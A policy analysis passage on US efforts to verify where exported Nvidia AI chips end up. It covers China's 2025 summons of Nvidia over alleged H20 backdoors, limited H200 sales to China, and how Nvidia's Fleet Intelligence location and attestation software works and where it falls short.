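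A better argument against a mandate is that the government could catch more smugglers by other means. Flynn would give BIS more money and staff. The Foundation for American Innovation supports another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their tips. An employee who has seen dummy servers in a warehouse could be more useful than any location ping. Neither measure would require changes to a chip or its software.

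But these measures would work better alongside location checks than instead of them. More inspectors would help only if they knew where to go, and they could start with a group of chips that had stopped responding to pings. Pings can also check a chip's location when potential whistleblowers don't know it was diverted or keep quiet about it.

### What Foster says Nvidia told him

In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when the technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to comment or confirm his account.

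Foster's word is the only evidence for these conversations, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. But he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood a technical discussion, since he has designed computer chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 also agreed with him that tracking technology was readily available.

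His account also fits other evidence of Nvidia's position. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". That is more cautious than "of course we can do this", since a feasible tool can still be years from working, but Nvidia later built a location tool.

If Foster is right, the people he spoke to disagreed with the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had called the same requirements potentially infeasible. They did not necessarily disagree with Reber, who never claimed that Nvidia was unable to check a chip's location. A company can believe a check is possible and still oppose a law requiring it because it fears losing customers. It is also unclear how much the representatives meant "this" to cover. Nvidia could probably add location software to chips whose owners cooperate, but that would not show that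 the system could catch determined smugglers worldwide.

Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt such tools voluntarily. He expected the company to face "a lot of political pressure" to verify where its chips were. The interview appeared on the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive, amid questions about Megaspeed. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that Huang was back in the job by 30 November, when the company announced an expansion of its export-control programmes.

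## China's accusation that the H20 could be tracked or shut down

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. American lawmakers had been saying for nearly three months that exported chips should have controls such as location checks or kill switches, and the CAC cited this as a reason to suspect that the H20 already had them. Nobody had shown that the chip contained either, and Congress had not passed the bill that would require location checks.

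### The summons

The CAC began its short announcement by stating that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It did not say what the problems were or who had found them. It then said that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold in China and to submit supporting documents.

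The state news agency Xinhua was a little more careful in English. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks", which leaves open whether the allegations are true.

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets regulators summon a company over a significant security risk and require it to deal with the problem. A summons is not normally a penalty. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia would have faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) even if it had failed to fix or disclose a flaw.

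A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat to Nvidia. China began reviewing Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and announced less than two months later that the company had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, had to remove Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of buying them. The CAC did not mention a review of Nvidia. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the summons as early-stage supervision rather than a formal investigation. A different Chinese regulator had already opened a formal antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024.

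### Which American experts?

The CAC did not name the experts who had supposedly called the technology mature. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the German technology site heise wrote that it knew of no confirmation that the technology was mature and could not tell which experts the regulator meant.

The CAC's most likely source is Bill Foster, who had told Reuters in May that tracking technology was readily available. But he had said that blocking unlicensed chips from starting up was harder, and that he still had to ask chip makers about it. If he was the source, the regulator presented a feature he hoped to develop as ready to use.

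The CAC also treated the existence of suitable technology as a reason to think Nvidia had used it in the H20. But tracking a chip this way requires someone to run the servers and the chip's owner to install software that responds to them. The bill before Congress would have applied only to later exports, so it could not have affected H20s already in China.

Washington would also have had little reason to track the H20 in the way Foster proposed. He wanted to find chips smuggled into China, but Nvidia was selling the H20 there legally. Investigators would have learned almost nothing new from a ping placing one within 100 km of Shanghai. A kill switch would have been far more useful to the United States in a crisis, and far more worrying for China.

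### The campaign in state media

Chinese officials had begun warning about foreign chips before the summons. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, posted on WeChat that manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices or software made abroad. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use domestic chips and operating systems. The passages that Geopolitechs quotes from the warning do not single out Nvidia.

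The day after the summons, People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, asked in a commentary how anyone could trust Nvidia. It said the company had to produce "convincing security proofs" to win back the market, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* (2025). Many news organisations treated the commentary as a message from the party's leadership.

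David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, notes that the commentary never appeared in the printed newspaper. Meng Fanzhe, a young editor on its commentary page, wrote it for a People's Daily account on WeChat and presented it in a chatty video. He did not sign it with the title the paper reserves for views agreed by the leadership. Bandurski thinks it was meant to make Nvidia uncomfortable, and that foreign outlets helped by making it sound more authoritative than it was. It was still official pressure, but Beijing could back away from it more easily than from a formal editorial.

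The most detailed technical claims came in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), published on 10 August by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It describes several ways to sabotage an H20. A hidden circuit in the part that manages the chip's power could cut the supply, or make the voltage unstable, once the chip reached a certain temperature or had run for a set time, such as 500 hours. Altered start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and stop it from running if the check failed. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most AI developers use, could deliver instructions to activate a backdoor and, with an internet connection, help to track the chip or steal files.

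Yuyuan Tantian also drew on the 2024 CNAS report about operating licences and other controls built into chips. CNAS had observed that many leading chips already contained much of what such a system would need, and suggested looser export rules for low-risk Chinese customers as an incentive. Yuyuan Tantian said that this, combined with Washington's decision to allow H20 sales, was a cause for serious concern.

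The timing makes this a weak argument. Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023, as De Zheng (2025) notes in a report for Deutsche Welle, and was selling it in China long before the July 2025 approval. Washington had also blocked those sales in April 2025, which would have been odd if it wanted China to install H20s with hidden controls.

The Global Times, a more combative sister paper of People's Daily, interviewed Chinese security specialists. In Ma and Wu's *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to install 'backdoors' in chips", 2025), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, says that a graphics chip's driver would be a good place to hide one. The driver, which lets a computer's operating system use the chip, is complicated and often updated, so few customers could inspect every version. Zhou suggests that malicious code in a driver could work out a device's position from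 nearby Wi-Fi networks. That is plausible for a laptop, but data-centre servers normally connect by cable.

Another example in the article came from Qianxin, a Chinese security company. In 2017, Russian researchers found an undocumented setting in Intel's Management Engine, a small separate processor built into Intel's chipsets. Qianxin suggests that the US National Security Agency may have asked for it. The setting shows that hardware can contain features customers don't know about, but it is a poor precedent for a kill switch because it turns off the Management Engine, not the computer.

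### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia replied on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Read literally, that would not rule out Yuyuan Tantian's 500-hour timer, which needs no remote signal. Days later, Nvidia ruled it out in a blog post denying that its chips had kill switches. On 22 August, Deutsche Welle reported Jensen Huang as saying that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it "very clear" there were none in the H20.

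These denials are somewhat credible because Nvidia could lose customers in every country, not just China, if anyone proved them false. But Nvidia can vouch only for what it knows. Zhou told the Global Times that American intelligence agencies might plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's cooperation, and he cited an earlier case in which he said they had altered the firmware of new hard drives. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to tell both governments that it could not track its chips. In May, when members of Congress were asking for tracking, Huang said it was impossible to find chips after their sale, according to Asia Times.

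### What anyone has found in the H20

Nobody appears to have published evidence of a hidden tracking or shutdown function in the H20, such as a circuit with no legitimate purpose, firmware containing a secret command, or network traffic from an H20 to an unexplained address. The CAC released no such evidence, and Yuyuan Tantian and the specialists in the Global Times described what someone could build but did not report finding it in the H20.

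Chinese laboratories have had plenty of H20s to examine. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025. That would be about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each, the price implied by an order for 300,000 H20s that Nvidia placed with TSMC in July 2025, which was worth about $3.6 billion according to Asia Times. A chip running day and night reaches 500 hours in three weeks, so a timer like the one Yuyuan Tantian described would have shut down many of them by the time of the summons, and their owners would have noticed.

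A better-hidden backdoor would be much harder to rule out. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and does not publish the source code of its key drivers and firmware, so outsiders can't quickly verify the company's denial by taking the chip apart. A timer set for several years, or a circuit triggered by an unusual signal, could escape ordinary testing. No evidence of a backdoor has emerged in more than a year, which counts against the accusation but doesn't disprove it.

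Some of the scenarios don't require a secret circuit. The H20 is a cut-down H100 and probably has the same secure boot, so Nvidia would control its firmware. If an update prevented the chip from starting without authorization, a customer who installed it might not find out until the chip stopped working. Customers of any chip maker that controls its chips' firmware face the same risk, including customers in the United States.

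Some engineers told Asia Times that the ordinary Nvidia software that data centres use to monitor their chips could also help to locate them, because each chip has its own serial number. This software normally reports to the data centre's operator. For Nvidia to receive the information, the operator would have to share it or some other code would have to send it out. A company could prevent such transmissions by keeping its servers off the internet, or detect them by monitoring outgoing traffic. Keeping servers offline would also block remote commands, but it would not stop a timer or a faulty update that an employee installed by hand.

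Nvidia would therefore have found it hard to produce the proof that the People's Daily commentary demanded. It could have let Chinese inspectors read the source code, but they would also have needed to check that the chips ran only that code, and to repeat the work after each update. These checks still would not have ruled out an extra circuit in the hardware.

### Why Beijing may have acted

A Chinese regulator would have been careless to ignore the possible security risk, whether or not the H20 was safe. The White House had recommended exploring location features in AI chips only a week before the summons. The United States had also shut out Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, over possible backdoors.

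Official advice to Chinese companies is also consistent with a security concern, because it most strongly discouraged the uses for which a backdoor would be most dangerous. According to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the authorities sent notices in the weeks around the summons discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work.

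Apart from possible backdoors, China had another reason to distrust American suppliers. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a government wary of American control over its supply of powerful chips. Washington could block sales again, as it had in April 2025. Chips already in China would be unaffected, but companies that had built their systems around Nvidia would be unable to buy more.

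Protecting Chinese chip makers would reduce that dependence, and much of the campaign served this aim. Yuyuan Tantian made two complaints unrelated to backdoors. It said the H20 had only about 20% of the H100's computing power and fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, performing 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt instead of the required 0.5. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies still bought Nvidia's chip for its faster memory and for CUDA. A security scare could give those companies a reason to switch.

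US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had strengthened this motive by saying publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could hold back Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply afterwards, and that China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for the chip's return.

The evidence that Beijing wanted a bargaining chip is mostly the timing of the summons. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that it came two weeks after Washington approved the H20 and days after US and Chinese officials held trade talks in Stockholm. An informal summons is a convenient threat because the regulator can quietly drop it or turn it into a formal review. But there is no public sign that Chinese negotiators offered to drop the matter in exchange for anything. The timing also fits the other explanations, because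 a large new supply of H20s was on its way.

These motives could all have contributed, and different agencies may have had different ones. China's treatment of Nvidia's next chip gives a better idea of how much each mattered.

### From the H20 to the H200

When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, Beijing again held back its own companies. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describes a deliberate restriction meant to support technological self-sufficiency. In January 2026 the press reported that China had approved some H200 purchases, but deliveries did not follow quickly. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the chip had not yet brought in any revenue from China and that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow imports.

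China relaxed its position in July. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. Feng adds that buyers also had to explain why they could not use a Chinese chip.

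In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

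By then, China was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US had licensed up to 100,000 H200s per company, so ByteDance and Tencent had each received about a tenth of that maximum. Most of the rest had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) says they had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity for them. Grunewald estimates that 40,000 H200s were in mainland China by November, which suggests that shipments continued but stayed small.

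The reported conditions concern how many chips a company needs, whether a Chinese product could replace them and where the chips will go. None requires Nvidia to hand over its source code or pass a technical test for backdoors, and China does not appear to have formally reviewed the company as it did Micron. Keeping most of the chips off the mainland could limit the damage from a backdoor but would also leave more of the mainland market to Huawei.

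Concern for domestic industry explains these decisions better than a belief that Nvidia's chips contain kill switches. Nvidia makes both the H20 and the H200, and both run closed firmware. By July 2026, Congress was also closer to requiring location checks than it had been at the time of the summons. If the CAC had found a backdoor in the H20, China probably would not have let two of its largest technology companies install tens of thousands of H200s. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to make up for the shortage of computing power soon. Other analysts expected the imports to give domestic chip makers time to catch up.

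Security concerns still seem to have had some influence on Beijing. The Straits Times reports that it had cited both cybersecurity and its own chip industry as reasons for holding back the H200. A government can worry about backdoors and still accept a modest number of foreign chips for commercial AI work, particularly if it keeps them out of ministries and the armed forces.

### Beijing's response to the chip bills

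In July 2026, China condemned US lawmakers' plan to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Liu warned of arbitrary damage to supply chains and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

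The remarks Chow quotes do not mention tracking, backdoors or remote shutdown, although a year earlier the CAC had used American demands for tracking to justify summoning Nvidia. But Liu was responding to the bills together, and the other two would restrict China's access to Blackwell chips and chip-making equipment. Those restrictions would do more immediate harm to Chinese companies than a location check on chips exported to Malaysia, so the embassy's focus on supply is not surprising.

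## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

In December 2025, four months after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, the company announced software that customers can use to monitor their data-centre chips. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, can also help to verify the chips' identity and location. Using it was voluntary, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to do so. Fleet Intelligence can't switch chips off or locate chips whose owners never installed it.

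### An optional service

In its launch post, Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool. Its dashboard shows companies with thousands of chips which ones are overheating, idle or starting to fail. Nvidia called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said that it could read data from a chip but not change the chip's settings. Nvidia also wrote in the post that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

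Nvidia did not mention location checks in the post, except to say that customers could group their machines by site. Reuters reported that the software had a location function, which can indicate the country a chip is operating in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Nvidia's assurance was about hardware, so this doesn't contradict it. The location comes from a program that the owner chooses to run, and a chip without that program reports nothing. The location function is harder to reconcile with Huang's statement in May 2025 that chips were impossible to find after their sale, although that remains largely true when owners don't cooperate.

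In May 2026 Nvidia opened the service to all owners, operators and renters of its recent data-centre chips, free of charge. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN had tried it first.

### What the customer installs and what it sends

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server with GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it does. As Nvidia's *Inventory* explains, an administrator then creates a token, which works like a password, and runs a command to enrol the server. The server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes.

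Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the information that the agent sends. Some of it is an inventory of the server, including its public internet address, the time it last started up, and the model, serial number and firmware version of each GPU. The rest is telemetry, meaning operating data that the agent measures repeatedly, such as temperature, power use, memory use, errors and how busy each part of the chip is. By default, the agent sends telemetry every minute and updates the inventory every hour, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*.

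The list does not include the customer's files or AI models, but the telemetry could reveal a good deal about the customer's work. It shows how much of the time a chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers, are active, and how much data the chips exchange. Someone with these figures for thousands of chips could probably tell when a company was training a large model. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a ping would, so customers who worry about workload verification have more reason to object to this telemetry than to the location function.

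### Proving which chip it is

Fleet Intelligence uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware, and the GPU signs them with its private key. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia records when it builds the firmware. The service also checks for a fresh random number in the reply. The chip then passes or fails the check, which runs once a day by default and can also be run on demand by the customer.

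Attestation would defeat some of the tricks that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. A dummy server has no working GPU to sign anything, and using a hair dryer to move a sticker doesn't change the key inside a chip.

However, when Nvidia released the service in May 2026, attestation worked only on Blackwell and the next generation, Vera Rubin. Owners of older Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and H20) can enrol them, but the service has to rely on the serial numbers that the agent reports. The agent runs on a machine the owner controls, so a determined owner could alter the agent to send false numbers. Outside researchers have already run a ping check on an H100, so Nvidia could probably extend attestation to Hopper chips.

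An early version of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software listed duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product, until the company fixed the fault, according to the software's release notes. Because smugglers have copied serial numbers to fool inspectors, an investigator could have mistaken this fault for fraud.

### Working out where it is

The location function pings a chip and compares the response time with the time expected for the chip's stated location, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Researchers have proposed ping-based checks that work on the same principle.

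Nvidia's technical documentation does not explain how the software locates servers. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* shows that the service can list a country, city, latitude and longitude for each server, but it gives no margin of error. The agent collects the server's public internet address but no measure of network timing. In version 1.5, Nvidia added a measure of network delay to its own systems, but this is for troubleshooting the flow of data from the agents.

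Nvidia's servers could still time the replies without the agent recording anything. The service could also or instead look up the internet address in a database, which would typically return a city and coordinates like those in the report.

The difference matters if the owner is trying to cheat. Suppose a server with eight B200s is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, but is actually in Shenzhen. Its owner could leave a cheap computer in Johor and route the server's internet traffic through it. A database lookup would find a Malaysian IP address. The chips would also pass attestation, because they are genuine and run Nvidia's firmware. The report could then list eight verified chips in Malaysia.

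A timing check from Singapore would be much harder to fool. Johor is just across the water, so a reply from there could arrive within a few milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen would arrive too late to show that the chips are in Johor.

Fleet Intelligence already does part of what a location check needs, because it sends each chip a random number and gets back a signature. Nvidia would also have to time the exchange from servers near the places it wanted to check. Measuring firmware probably takes a chip longer than signing a number, so a separate request that only required a signature would give a tighter limit on the chip's distance from the server.

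The customer also gives each server a "compute zone", a label such as the name of a data centre. The label records only where the customer says the server is.

### Who sees the results

Customers log in to Nvidia's cloud portal to see the results. The data is stored on Nvidia's servers, so Nvidia has it too. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but customers can change the period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. That makes sense for a maintenance tool, but in an audit, the company under investigation shouldn't decide how long the evidence is kept.

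An outsider such as BIS could see the results in a signed inventory report. Nvidia's *Reports* describes how a customer can download a list of its machines with Nvidia's digital signature, which any third party can check. According to Nvidia, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. BIS would therefore not have to trust a list compiled by the customer.

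But the signature doesn't prove that the locations are right or that the list is complete. Customers can limit a report to certain sites, groups of machines or dates. A neocloud with 5,000 chips in Malaysia and 2,000 missing could produce a valid report on the 5,000. To notice the gap, an auditor would need a separate record of all 7,000, which could come from Nvidia's sales data or from the register of exported chips that the Chip Security Act would allow.

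### What happens when the customer turns it off

A customer can leave the service with a single command. The agent then sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrols it again, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The customer can also keep the agent running but turn off attestation or the inventory reports. The chips work as before in all these cases.

The service's dashboard charts the share of machines that were online over the past ten days, and its reports still list machines that the customer has removed, with the date of removal. When use is voluntary, a machine may stop reporting only because the customer has lost interest, but if use were compulsory, a thousand machines stopping in the same week would be a good reason for an on-site inspection.

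Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip, because its agent only reads data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China through the service, it could not use the service to switch them off, though it might learn how they got there. Nvidia's control over firmware is separate from Fleet Intelligence.

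The service also can't search for chips. If smugglers take a new server straight from a Malaysian warehouse to Shenzhen, its buyers there have no reason to enrol it. At most, comparing Fleet Intelligence's enrolments with a list of the chips each customer received would show that a chip was never enrolled. Nvidia sells mostly through server makers, so it would need their delivery records to compile that list.

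### The requirement for foreign neoclouds

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence "for non-US Neocloud providers". It described the software as a secure tool that customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. A year earlier, it had promoted the same software as a way to keep chips running.

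Nvidia made no distinction between new and existing customers, so the requirement appears to cover every neocloud outside the United States, including those that already have Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia did not say in the announcement when the requirement starts or whether customers must enrol chips they bought earlier.

It also doesn't explain how Nvidia will enforce the requirement. The obvious way is to refuse further orders from neoclouds that don't comply. That would be a powerful threat to a neocloud that wants to keep growing, but not to a front company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear. Nvidia could deter front companies by holding back part of each order until the first chips were enrolled.

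Nvidia said it would "continue conducting" visits to customers after delivery to make sure that products stay where they are allowed to be, but it gave no number or schedule and did not announce any new site checks. Such visits do not always establish where chips are, as the Megaspeed case shows.

Nvidia also said that Fleet Intelligence "covers over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, takes this to mean the number of chips that customers monitor with it, not the number whose location has been confirmed. Nvidia did not say how many of these GPUs belong to foreign neoclouds or are new enough for attestation. The total is small for a company of Nvidia's size, and lower than the number of chips that Megaspeed alone imported.

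### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November, two weeks before Nvidia's announcement. Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that it is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it finishes considering public comments. Martin quotes BIS as saying that the five countries where most buyers now need a licence "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

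Fleet Intelligence could help companies get these licences. A neocloud in Malaysia that can show where its existing chips are has a better case for receiving more. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia's products and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped to get approval, but complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement.

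The tool is much less useful for the other part of the rule, which covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose such a company rents 10,000 B200s in Johor. Every chip could pass attestation, reply quickly to Singapore and appear in a signed report as being in Malaysia. The telemetry would show that the chips were busy, but the agent does not collect the renter's name. To identify the renter, an exporter or BIS would need the neocloud's contracts and customer checks.

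Nvidia announced its plans for the rule separately from the Fleet Intelligence requirement. It said it was applying the rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

### How the tool compares with the bill

The table compares Fleet Intelligence with Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, the most recent full version of the Chip Security Act.

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 amendment | Fleet Intelligence |
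|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Exporters or others whom Commerce specifies, whoever makes the chip | Neoclouds outside the United States that use Nvidia's chips |
| When it applies | When someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad | After the customer has installed the software |
| Evidence | Audits, company declarations, pings or another method that can show whether a chip has been diverted | Reported location, plus attestation on Blackwell and newer chips |
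| Failed checks | Commerce may require a report to BIS | No announced duty to report |
| Central register | Commerce may keep one | Nvidia holds a list of enrolled machines |
| Disabling chips | The Act does not direct Commerce to require it | Not possible with the tool |

Fleet Intelligence would not have met the original bill's requirement for location verification before export, because customers install Nvidia's agent after the chip arrives. It fits the later version of the bill better, because Commerce could choose among several methods. If Nvidia times replies from nearby servers and links them to a chip's signature, the tool could provide good evidence that the chip is not in China. If it relies on internet addresses, Commerce should treat its results as little better than a company's declaration of where the chip is.

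The requirement also leaves out many buyers. Nvidia has not defined "neocloud", but the word would not normally cover a university, a manufacturer with its own data centre or a distributor. The supposed buyer in the Florida smuggling case was an estate agency. The bill would let Commerce set rules for all these buyers, and for chips made by AMD and other companies.

Under the bill, a government department would also decide what evidence is good enough. Nvidia now chooses the method, runs the service and signs the reports, although it could lose sales if the reports exposed a large customer. CSET proposed an independent operator to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. BIS could reduce the problem by testing the location function itself and comparing signed reports with the results of surprise inspections.

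### Whether required use fits Nvidia's August 2025 position

Much of David Reber's August 2025 blog post is consistent with the new requirement. Reber opposed kill switches and hidden controls in hardware. Fleet Intelligence is neither, because it cannot stop a chip, and customers install the software themselves and can read the agent's code.

But Reber defended software features that were "optional" and under the user's control, and said customers should consent to monitoring. A foreign neocloud can still remove the agent, but it could lose its supply of new chips if Nvidia enforces its requirement. This consent is weaker than the kind Reber described, and much the same as customers would have if a law required a location check.

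Mike Flynn distinguishes between companies checking chip locations for commercial reasons and governments requiring such checks. This distinction could help Nvidia, because its requirement is formally a company policy. But Nvidia says the policy's purpose is to support BIS audits, so a customer in Malaysia may see little difference between it and a government mandate.

Reber also warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. Fleet Intelligence is not built into the chip, but a foreign neocloud must now send detailed operating data to an American company so that the US government can audit it. The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds.

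## How pressure from both governments moved Nvidia

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that nobody could find Nvidia's chips after they were sold and that there was no evidence of smuggling. By December 2026 Nvidia was telling foreign neoclouds to run software that can report where their chips are, and Huang had told the Senate that smuggling does happen. Most of the pressure behind this change came from Washington. Beijing had objected to tracking before Nvidia announced any tool for it, but by late 2026 Chinese companies were buying so few Nvidia chips that Nvidia had less to lose by ignoring the objection.

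### Four choices and three audiences

Nvidia could sell chips with no location control, offer optional software, require location checks or build in remote disabling. The table shows how Washington, Beijing and other foreign customers have responded to each choice, or probably would. Entries marked "documented" are supported by a public statement or action, while those marked "inferred" are judgements based on each party's interests or its response to something similar.

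| Choice | Washington | Beijing | Other foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Documented: a House committee voted 42–0 for a bill that would end this | Documented: the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected controls in the H20. Inferred: Beijing prefers chips without them | Inferred: most prefer this, unless it makes export licences harder to get |
| Opt-in software | Documented: the White House recommended exploring location checks without making them compulsory; Congress kept working on a mandate after Nvidia announced its tool | Inferred: officials would discourage sensitive users from installing it | Documented: IREN, a cloud company based in Australia, tried it early. Inferred: customers value it mainly for maintenance |
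| Required location checks | Documented: sponsors in both parties want exporters to check, though the latest full version of the bill also allows audits and company declarations | Documented: the CAC cited American demands for tracking when it summoned Nvidia. Inferred: Beijing would reject such checks on chips in China | Documented: Huang has said that some customers and countries might refuse; a seller with a hub in Malaysia would accept if it helped to get licences |
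| Remote disabling | Documented: Foster plans a bill on operating licences, but the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch | Documented: the CAC cited "remote shutdown" as a risk. Inferred: Beijing would keep such chips out of most uses | Inferred: strong opposition, because a foreign government could stop their work |

The White House has asked for less than Congress has, stopping short of asking for a law. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, has confirmed that the administration is exploring location verification, according to CAIS Action Fund.

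Washington and Beijing are mostly worried about different chips, so their demands conflict less than they seem to. American investigators want to know whether a B300 sold to Malaysia is still there, while Chinese regulators worry about the H20s and H200s in Chinese data centres. Software lets Nvidia treat these chips differently, because a neocloud in Johor can install the program and a buyer in Shanghai can leave it out, whereas a circuit built into every chip would be in both places. This may be one reason Nvidia has fought hardware controls much harder than location software. Software experts also told Reuters in December 2025 that the company could build location verification without making its products less secure.

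However, Nvidia's requirement covers "non-US Neocloud providers" and has no stated exception for China. So a Hong Kong neocloud renting out licensed H200s would seem to need Fleet Intelligence, which would send information about its machines to an American company. The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over a suspected tracker would probably object to that. Nvidia may rarely face this problem, because the largest known buyers of H200s in mainland China, ByteDance and Tencent, are internet companies rather than neoclouds.

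Other countries may object too. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. He was admitting that the requirement could cost Nvidia sales, as David Reber had warned in his August 2025 blog post.

### What Nvidia had to lose in China

Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its total. When Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion worth of chips and purchase commitments. It also told investors that it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

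The US government decided in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, but Nvidia earned very little from them because Chinese officials were by then telling companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and left data-centre chip sales to China out of its forecast for the following quarter.

Sales of the H200 have brought back some of Nvidia's business in China, but on worse terms. The US government takes 25% of what Nvidia earns from selling the chip there, which Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) calls an export tax. Nvidia's reported revenue from China was $2.4 billion in its most recent quarter, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate, a little over half of what China brought in before the dispute. But the rest of the company has grown much larger. Nvidia's total revenue was $57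 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so $2.4 billion would be about 4% of the total even if the company had not grown since.

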